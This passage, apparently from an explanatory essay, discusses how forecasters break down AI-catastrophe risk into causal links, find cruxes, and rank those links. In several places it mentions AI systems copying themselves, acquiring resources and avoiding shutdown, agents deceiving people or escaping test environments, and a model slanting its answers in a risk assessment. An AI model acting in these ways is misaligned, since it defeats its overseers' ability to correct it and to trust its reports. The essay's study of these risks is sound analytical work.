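3. If it comes from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, or it doesn't. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusted to retaliate would have no such model.
4. If it has a model, it expects the catastrophe, or it doesn't, for example because it has made a mistake.

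Every possible future belongs to one of five groups. A user estimates the chance of each branch and the risk of catastrophe within each group, and the total risk is a weighted average, like Ann's. The user can choose which danger to estimate (from the release of a bioweapon to human extinction) and over how many years, and can enter one figure higher up the tree instead of filling in all the branches below it. Building the tree changed the team's views. They hadn't thought much about well-intentioned AI making a catastrophic mistake, and now consider it significantly more likely.

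The website also has a "crux analysis" that runs the swap test on two sets of answers. A crux is a link or question on which a change of mind would substantially move a person's forecast. For each figure, a green bar shows how far person A's total would move towards person B's if A adopted B's figure, and an amber bar shows how far B's total would move towards A's if B adopted A's. A bar points right if the swap would narrow the gap between the totals and left if it would widen it.

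In Herrington's example, A puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the danger comes from several AIs, and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would move A's overall forecast by 2.2 points, and adopting A's would move B's by 2.4. Each shift is the 5-point difference multiplied by the probability that person gives the branch, so A thinks the branch is about 44% likely and B about 48%. They agree fairly closely about how likely the branch is, and differ more about how dangerous it would be.

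Users can enter a range for each figure, and the website has two ways of combining the ranges. The worst-case mode treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. The independent mode treats them as the 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. If Dina gave each of her three links a range of 10 points either way, the worst case would put her total between 11% and 32%, while independent sampling would give roughly 14% to 26%. The worst case is wider because it includes the case where she is wrong in the same direction on all three links. Herrington generally recommends the independent mode, which is reasonable if the errors are unrelated. An "uncertainty reduction" view shows how much the range for the total would shrink if the user became more certain about one figure.

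The website also has preset answers for prominent people in the AI debate. An AI model generated these answers from the people's public statements, and the people haven't endorsed them. A public statement may include someone's total, but many different sets of figures give the same total, as Ben's and Carla's do. Comparing two presets could therefore produce a convincing chart of a disagreement that the two people don't have.

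Several commenters thought the tree left out the questions they cared about. One wanted to know whether AI progress will be slow or fast, how likely today's alignment techniques are to keep working, and whether governments will start to take extinction risk seriously. Another thought the last two splits, about what the AI knows and expects, were irrelevant. That commenter's forecast depended mostly on whether governments agree on a strong enough ban and on how hard alignment is. A member of the project defended the split about internal models as a way to separate modern AI from older systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, but accepted that parts of any shared structure would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others".

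This is a serious limitation for finding cruxes. Suppose two people differ only about whether there will be a ban, and both think a ban would halve the risk from every kind of AI. The website would show them disagreeing about the risk in all four AI groups. Each swap would close part of the gap, but none of the bars would represent the ban. Splits like this are easy to agree on partly because they don't commit anyone to a view about what causes what, so they can miss the cause that two people disagree about.

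The wording of a link can mislead people too. *are we locked into p doom*, a post by another member of the project, criticizes the usual arguments for treating questions of definition as questions of fact, and calls probabilities for such claims "intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure". If Dina counts an AI that seizes control by accident as trying to take over, and Emil doesn't, some of the difference between 50% and 5% comes only from their definitions. They should agree on what each link means before they exchange figures. The post also argues that the team's early trees focused too much on the AI and too little on the world around it. It proposes asking instead whether AI would make dangerous conditions worse faster than people could correct them.

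### Double crux

People can also look for the source of a disagreement without a map or any numbers. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), written for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, describes one technique. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, and each would change their mind about the first claim if they changed their mind about the second. For example, a dispute over whether pupils should wear uniforms might rest on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, which is closer to something they could check. Each person lists their own cruxes, the claims that would change their mind, before they compare lists, so that neither influences the other. In a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien says they have succeeded once they accept the same if-then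 statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" is true.

The second link is very nearly a double crux for Dina and Emil, but Carlsmith and the superforecasters don't have one, because even if he adopted their figure for whether nearly everyone loses power, his total would still be three times theirs. In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that most disagreements between thoughtful people lack a double crux, because such people usually base their views on many considerations, and one person's crux may not be the other's. He recommends a method he has seen good philosophers use. They list the strongest considerations on each side, rank them by how much each person's view depends on them and how far apart the two people are on them, and work down the list until the next item no longer seems worth the time. Two people who have a causal map can use the swap test to get a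 first draft of that list.

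## Does identifying the links bring people closer?

Two people can find out exactly where they differ and still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk looked for their cruxes together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two groups ended almost as far apart as they had started.

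### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

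The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. All but one resolve by about 2030.

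| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that the discussions worked. The same person was the concerned group's median forecaster both times, and lowered their forecast because others had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. No one in the concerned group raised their forecast, and three of the six who lowered theirs gave similar reasons.

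Some people did change their forecasts in response to other participants. One sceptic doubled their forecast because most people's were higher. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum had made them take more seriously the possibility that AI takes over without killing everyone.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason the groups still disagreed. At the end, the researchers asked both groups for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other side's arguments closely matched that side's own. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement, though nobody has tried it.

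### Value of discrimination

The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from a question. To measure how much closer an answer would bring two people, Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of discrimination (VOD), which is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer:

VOD = D(a, b) − [p × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − p) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here a and b are the two people's current forecasts, a₁ and b₁ are their forecasts if the event happens, and a₀ and b₀ are their forecasts if it doesn't. The two people may disagree about how likely the event is, so p is a compromise, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence added up in both directions, which simplifies to

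D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, because its answer is expected to push the two people further apart.

In the study's example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. Both give doom a 60% chance if AGI comes. If it doesn't, Alice gives doom a 60% chance and Bob gives it 0.4%. Their overall probabilities of doom are therefore 60% and 1%, and their disagreement is 1.28, using logarithms to base 10. It would fall to zero if AGI came and rise to 1.53 if it didn't. At a compromise probability of 50% that AGI comes, the expected disagreement is 0.77, which is 40% less than now.

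The study's leading question achieved much less. It asks whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar project will conclude that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had this as their most convergent crux, counting both the quick and the longer version. The pair in the middle of the ranking for the longer version, under the aliases Blake and Yael, answered as follows:

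| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the expected disagreement is 5.35% lower than the current one. The study's headline result, that one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap, comes from this 5.35% reduction. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply it by 22.7 to get 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a narrowing of 1.0 point, so the result is about the same on either scale.

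The gap between Blake and Yael would widen if METR found these abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

### Why one question rarely closes a large gap

A consistent forecaster can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's probabilities, average 22.9%, the same as Yael's current forecast. Yael therefore expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points on average. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so Blake expects the gap to shrink to 20.9 points.

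The expected narrowing therefore depends on their disagreement about whether the event will happen. Yael's probability for the event is 9.3 points above the compromise, and Yael's forecast differs by 11.1 points depending on whether the event happens. Multiplying 0.093 by 11.1 gives the 1.0 point.

Answering a question can close a large gap between two people's forecasts only if they strongly disagree about the answer and it would greatly change at least one of their forecasts. Alice and Bob met both conditions, but the real participants rarely did. The two groups' medians were furthest apart on whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, which the concerned group thought 80% likely and the sceptics 10%. Yet the answer wouldn't have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either group.

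The ceiling on lift also means that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%. One sceptic noticed this during the project. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded it was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

The 5% figure covers only one question at a time. The researchers didn't ask what would happen if several events occurred together. In the Conditional Trees study, a combination of four events would have raised superforecasters' average forecast more than tenfold, so all the evidence that arrives by 2030, taken together, could close more of the gap than any single answer.

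### Different cruxes for each group

The table shows the groups' median answers for seven of the questions. The last column shows the median, across all pairs, of the share of disagreement that the answer would close. A minus sign means the answer would add to the disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if yes / no (concerned) | Catastrophe if yes / no (sceptics) | Disagreement closed |
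|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters' median risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% |
| US requires tests before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% |
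| US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 20% / 23% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% | −10.3% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The question about alignment researchers was also the most divisive. Both groups expected these researchers not to change their minds, a result that would make the concerned group more worried and leave the median sceptic's view unchanged.

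The concerned group's other top questions were mostly about whether anyone can align AI. The sceptics were more interested in whether technology capable of killing everyone will exist, and in real cases of AI seeking power. Researchers could answer one group's main questions without changing the other's forecasts.

Small differences in the table may be noise. According to the documentation for the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the same participant could report a different overall forecast from one question to the next. Forecasts also depended on how long participants spent on a question. One question was about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. In the quick round, the concerned group's median forecast if this happened was 37%, well above their starting point. After about an hour's work it was 17%, so the same event now lowered their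 forecast instead of raising it.

### Disagreement about the longer term

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

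| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Some of this agreement comes from the broader definition. The concerned group's starting forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of outcomes by then it was less than five times theirs. The gap in percentage points was slightly larger for the broader set, so whether the groups look closer depends on whether their forecasts are compared by ratio or by percentage points.

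The two groups disagreed most about what happens after AI matches people at most cognitive work. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems. They also saw no strong reason to expect AI to develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, and thought doing so would be very hard. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

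### What has happened since the study?

The METR question is open until the end of 2030, and related evidence is growing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says agents can now complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. The report also rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much the agent deceived people. But the question requires all three abilities under realistic conditions, so a long programming task or a single escape from a test environment doesn't settle it.

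The question may never get a clear answer. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary of a METR post, METR now gives lower priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and is focusing on general autonomy. If nobody runs a suitable test, a "no" in 2030 will be weak evidence that AI lacks these abilities, even though that answer was supposed to reassure the concerned group.

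No published follow-up seems to have asked the same 22 people for new forecasts, so we don't know whether they have changed their minds in the way they predicted. The study gives some reason to doubt that people know how they will react. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts when policymakers began to pay attention. One went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason.

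### Why did the forecasts stay so far apart?

The simplest explanation is that the decisive evidence will arrive too late. It has the most numerical support, since the groups' expected dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart, and the concerned group's most informative question wouldn't resolve until 2070. But timing can't explain the whole disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most cognitive work this century, yet their probabilities that it would then kill everyone differed by a factor of hundreds.

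The concerned participants and the sceptics also differ in how much they trust long arguments. If researchers found a solution to alignment that worked in theory, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 2%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader objected that this is a general difference in worldview only if the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the past. The study's questions covered only AI, so its results can't show which view is right.

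The groups may also have broken the question into different steps. One concerned participant said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of all the steps needed for survival. Two people who reason in these different ways can't simply swap figures, because each person's estimates are for steps that the other's calculation doesn't include.

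Molly Hickman, who worked on the study, discusses this problem in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, written with Rajashree Agrawal. She treats each conditional forecast as a parameter in a person's model of the world, but people build their models from different basic concepts. Arjun might think in terms of general institutional competence and expect governments to handle two crises equally well, so once he knows the answer about the first crisis, he would learn little from the second. Bernice judges governments separately in each crisis and needs both answers. Hickman suggests that they forecast on each other's trees and discuss whether they disagree about the parameters, their weights or the correlations between them. She tried a related exercise at a forecasting conference in 2023, but it tested who could write the most informative questions,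 not whether people came to agree.

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of disagreement. Divergence is the distance between two people's judgements, such as the gap between 0.1% and 25%. Misalignment is a difference in how they represent the subject, which psychologists can measure by asking people how similar various items are and comparing the patterns in their answers. Misaligned people can still make the same judgement, as Galileo and Pope Urban VIII would have about the date of an eclipse, despite disagreeing about whether the Earth went round the sun.

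Misalignment can make people disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two people each give a claim a 50% chance. One believes a source is right 80% of the time, and the other believes it is right 20% of the time. When the source endorses the claim, the first person moves to 80% and the second to 20%. More reports from the source would widen the gap, so they would do better to look for evidence about the source's reliability.

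Something similar could happen with the METR question. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be bad news because dangerous AI would be closer than they expected. Others thought it would be good news because the evaluators had caught the problem. Participants were just as divided about how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought the risk would rise, eight thought it would fall, and four thought it would stay the same, and there was disagreement within both camps.

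These splits don't prove that people had different maps. Two people can agree that growth has both good and bad effects but disagree about which is stronger. They may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked whether AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a model defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically counts.

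People can directly compare the structures of published stories about the future of AI. In a mapping project that began in 2026, *AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* split at the claim that defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time. But the project explains the split by the speed of adoption, which is a different link. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people will adopt AI more slowly than companies develop it, while *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition will speed up adoption. So even the people drawing the map haven't clearly identified the crux. They still plan to get feedback from the stories' authors and add forecasts. Until then, the maps can suggest where two stories diverge, but they can't show how much of a difference in risk each split explains.

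Different structures are a plausible reason why the 2023 study found so few shared cruxes, but the study couldn't test this properly because the researchers gave everyone the same questions and didn't ask participants to draw their own maps.

### No comparison group

The study also had no comparison group that argued only about the totals. Without one, we can't tell whether looking for cruxes brought people slightly closer, made no difference or kept them apart. The institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants also tried to persuade each other about AI risk, produced similarly little convergence. That comparison is weak, though, because most of the participants were different, and those in the 2023 study were chosen because they strongly disagreed.

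A better test would randomly assign pairs of people to discuss the links, discuss only the totals, or not talk. All three groups would see the same news, so a difference between them would be evidence about the method. The researchers should also measure how well each person predicts the other's figures before and after the discussion, because people may understand a disagreement much better without changing their forecasts.

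## What can make a ranking of links wrong?

People who agree about every link can still be wrong about which ones matter most, because their ranking reflects only the links on their map and the numbers they gave them. The map can leave out the main danger even when the arithmetic is correct. The ranking also depends on choices that have nothing to do with AI, such as how finely someone divides the argument.

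### Splitting and merging links

Splitting a link into steps can lower its rank without changing the forecast. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that nearly everyone loses power, given his earlier premises. Making that link certain would multiply his total by 2.5, which ties it for first with the difficulty of building safe systems. Suppose an analyst splits the link into two steps: AI systems overcome the efforts to stop them, and people never regain power. If each step has a 63% chance given everything before it, the two multiply to about 40% and the total is still 5.1%. But making either step certain multiplies the total by only 1.58, barely more than for a 65% link (1.54), so the difficulty of building safe systems now ranks first alone.

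Variance shares have the same weakness, because splitting a link can change its rank. When each of Carlsmith's links could lie anywhere between his figure and the superforecasters' median, the loss of power alone accounted for 54% of the variance (its first-order index). If we split that link into three independent, equally uncertain steps, each step accounts for 17%, just below the 18% for trillion-dollar damage.

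Merging several links into one can make the combined link rank higher. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, the overall probability would be 2.9 times as high if the difficulty of building safe systems were certain, and 5 times as high if the last premise were certain. The last premise has a larger effect largely because it combines three of the original six.

Splitting can also change people's estimates. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault trees*, using diagrams whose branches are categories of things that could go wrong. People thought a branch was more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Adding detail to some or all of the branches had only small effects.

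A more detailed model isn't necessarily better. A two-valued variable with three two-valued parents needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Few of those 1,024 figures would be based on evidence. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

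### Routes and loops missing from the map

No method can rank a causal route that is missing from the map, and people are bad at noticing such omissions. In the fault-tree experiments, participants were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out of the tree.

A missing route can also change the ranking of the links that are on the map. Carlsmith has suggested that safe systems might be easy to build and people might "mess up anyway". Suppose this has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if developers can build APS systems, have strong incentives to, and could easily make them safe. This route would add 3.1 percentage points to his total, raising it to 8.3%. If it were certain that safe systems are hard to build, the total would then be multiplied by 1.56 instead of 2.5. That is about the same effect as if it were certain that APS systems are feasible.

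Jackson and colleagues say that many current risk models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. They think such models can still be useful for comparing interventions, but are less suited to deciding whether a system is safe enough. Using them for comparison seems right as long as the interventions affect only the scenarios in the model. A measure that prevents one of those scenarios but makes an omitted one possible would look more effective than it is.

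Feedback loops are harder to add than missing routes, because a Bayesian network can't contain them. For example, AI that speeds up AI research could lead to better AI, which speeds up research further. Safety measures can also form a loop, since accidents lead to new rules, which affect later accidents.

Leaving out half of that loop could mislead. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident in the next few years. Governments tighten their rules 80% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time otherwise. The later risk of catastrophe is 2% with tighter rules and 10% without them, so the total risk is 7.5%. Raising the chance of an incident to 40% lowers the total to 7.0%, because incidents make tighter rules more likely. On a map with no arrow from incidents to rules, changing the chance of an incident would have no effect on the total.

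An analyst can unroll a loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that this year's incidents affect next year's rules. Ten variables over five years become fifty, and each needs its own table unless the analyst assumes the tables stay the same from year to year. The workshop paper also mentions simulating the individual actors, or keeping a simple map and updating it often, but participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

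### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Multiplying Silver's figures for the remaining two gives Trump a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but his chance in prediction markets was about 74%.

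Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists stages that an event must pass through, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small number. He thinks three mistakes usually contribute:

- People don't make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Even if they try, they don't change their minds as much as they would if they had really seen those stages happen.
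- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push the answer towards zero for almost anything.

The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his conclusion that this is "a doomed methodology".

In Silver's example, the ranking could be wrong even if the 2% total is right. Silver's six equal figures make every stage equally important. But if the last two stages really had a 74% chance given the first four, the total would still be about 2% if each of the first four had a chance of about 40%. Making an early stage certain would then multiply the total by 2.5, while making either late stage certain would multiply it by no more than about 1.25.

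Failing to condition properly is especially bad for rankings because it makes late links look too improbable, and improbable links rank highly. The mistake probably grows along the chain, because later links require people to imagine more surprises. Suppose a forecaster gives the loss of power a 5% chance but would say 20% after living through a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Making that link certain appears to multiply the total by 20, when it should multiply it by 5. The loss of power is the fifth of Carlsmith's six premises and came first in several rankings, so part of its apparent importance could come from this error.

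Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death would be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional. For example, he had thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He saw simulation as the only main route to revival, and gave repairing the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance.

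Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises well enough, and sees this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks that listing the steps makes people notice obstacles they would otherwise forget. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Businesses can measure each rate, though, which AI forecasters mostly can't. A comment on Yudkowsky's post provides better evidence. It quotes someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and who said that top forecasters there used the method all the time.

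The method is sound if each probability is properly conditional. The first and third mistakes Yudkowsky describes are in the figures people put into it, and the second is treating one chain as the only route. All three are common enough to check for, but none justifies rejecting a long chain without examining it.

### Catastrophe as a chain, or survival as a chain

Nate Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a related criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thinks the answer depends heavily on whether the forecast lists the steps required for catastrophe or the steps required for survival. If a cautious person gives each step a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% when catastrophe requires six steps and 98.4% when survival does.

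Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and competently address it (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. Soares says these aren't his own figures, but they show how the framing can change the ranking as well as the total. Having enough time is the most important link here, and making it certain would double the chance of survival. Easy alignment ranks last, whereas in Carlsmith's chain the difficulty of alignment ties for first and timing ranks lower.

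Carlsmith replies that some arguments do need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it would be silly to complain about the number of steps. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument "at the joints", into as many steps as it really has. If one hidden cause makes several steps more likely, it should be a step itself. For example, Silver could have asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI risk, Carlsmith suggests fast AI progress and general civilisational incompetence as candidates.

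He also questions whether survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If it doesn't, the chance of survival could be higher than 22.5%. For example, if humanity always survived when all three held, and had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one failed, its overall chance would be 46%. Carlsmith doubts that his own chain misses much, because he thinks well under half of the risk from power-seeking AI lies outside his premises. Soares agrees that some conclusions require many things to be true, and he thinks survival is one of them.

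Pessimistic arguments can also exaggerate a risk, either by hiding many steps in a short claim such as "AI will escape our control and kill everyone" or by listing many routes to the risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes can make the total far too high. For example, a person who won't give any route less than a 1% chance will find a total risk of at least 50% after listing 50 mutually exclusive routes. The post's author rarely sees anyone do this addition explicitly. More often, people just say that things could go wrong in many ways, which is harder to check.

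### Can anyone test a ranking?

The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Researchers can check flood models against records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues say that even for cyberattacks, estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to know what they could have done without it.

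The workshop paper therefore suggests checking whether the links keep the same order of importance when the estimates come from different people or methods. Estimates from Carlsmith and the superforecasters allow a small test. The table shows how many times larger each total would be if one link became certain.

| Link | Carlsmith's figures | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone loses power | 2.5 | 20 |
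| Safe systems much harder to build | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 1.5 | 4 |
| APS systems feasible | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Strong incentives | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Loss of power is a catastrophe | 1.05 | 2.5 |

The loss of power is at the top in both columns, and incentives are near the bottom. But the last premise moves from sixth place to third, and the rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.4. I trust the top of this ranking more than the middle, though both sides could have made the same mistake about the top.

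Jackson and colleagues say that a stable ranking doesn't show that a model is accurate. Everyone who fills in the same map is missing the same routes, so they can all agree on the wrong links. An unstable ranking is more informative, because it means at least some of the orderings are wrong. In the *Conditional Trees* study, the scores for questions about 2030 were almost unrelated between the two surveys, so neither ranking of those questions is reliable.

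Researchers can sometimes test a single link. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking than novices without it. If a risk model predicted that access would double their success rate, the study tests that prediction fairly, as long as the modellers didn't use its results to make the prediction. But researchers can't tell from the study alone whether the link is ranked correctly, because its rank also depends on all the other links.

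### Using several models

Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models. A model for deciding whether AI has crossed a danger threshold may work poorly for choosing between safety measures. Comparing models with different structures can also show which assumptions matter, because changing those assumptions changes the results.

Two models can give different totals for a risk but rank safety measures in the same order. Suppose the risk is 1% in one model and 20% in the other. Measure A would cut it to 0.5% in the first model and 8% in the second, while measure B would cut it to 0.8% and 15%. A reduces the risk more in both models, so people who disagree about the total could still choose A over B if the two cost the same. They may not agree that A is worth paying for, since it removes half a percentage point of risk in the first model and 12 points in the second.

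Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better. That isn't possible for AI catastrophes, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a source, and several are based on Carlsmith's chain.

### A failure-mode analysis without numbers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) describes routes to extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control. It gives no probabilities and doesn't rank its assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing the routes in two assessments before comparing the final figures, since the figures may refer to different things.

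They also warn against multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access together for every kind of risk. If any factor is zero, the result is zero, even when a risk remains. A person can misuse an AI system that has no autonomy, and an AI without direct access to anything can still influence people who act on its advice.

Their accounting has a separate place for what a map of disasters would miss. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and E is any of the three permanent outcomes, then

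P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The last term includes a gradual loss of control in which no disaster happens. The term drops out only if someone assigns it a probability of zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show why changing a link before a catastrophe may change the links after it. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in eight of them. A safety measure prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the other two. Then three futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in two. The chance of recovery has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the risk of a permanent outcome by this route has halved, from 2% to 1%. An analyst who ranked safety measures by how much they improved recovery would reject this one.

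Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision, but without them we can't use the paper to decide which route to work on first. It is probably most useful as a checklist for drawing a map. Researchers could also measure some of the links it names, such as the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance of stopping it once detected, though results from today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones.

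### Language models as a source of estimates

Asking people for dozens of conditional probabilities is slow and expensive, and few experts know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. Language models can fill in a whole map in minutes. They also make it cheap to test stability by asking again with different wording.

But asking one model a hundred times is not like asking a hundred experts. If the model has learned a popular but mistaken argument from its training data, it may repeat the mistake every time, and the ranking will look very stable. Different models may share the mistake, since they learn from much of the same text. Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models were biased towards well-represented contexts and that different models gave inconsistent answers. Giving the models expert personas helped.

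Using AI systems to estimate the risks from AI is also circular. A capable model might detect that it is part of a risk assessment and slant its answers. Even if its estimates are good, policymakers may trust them less than human estimates. Jackson and colleagues favour combining language models with human experts, but nobody has shown that the models' estimates of AI risk are accurate in absolute terms. For now, the models' answers seem most useful for finding links whose rank changes with the wording, which people can then examine more carefully.

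### Checks an analyst can run

Redrawing the map is the best test of its structure. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the original draws the new one, starting from survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose the chain for survival has a 60% chance of holding, and people would have a 25% chance of surviving if it failed. The total chance of survival is then 70%, which leaves 30% for catastrophe. If the original map puts catastrophe at 5%, the 25-point difference must come from routes to catastrophe that it left out or from wrong figures on one of the maps.

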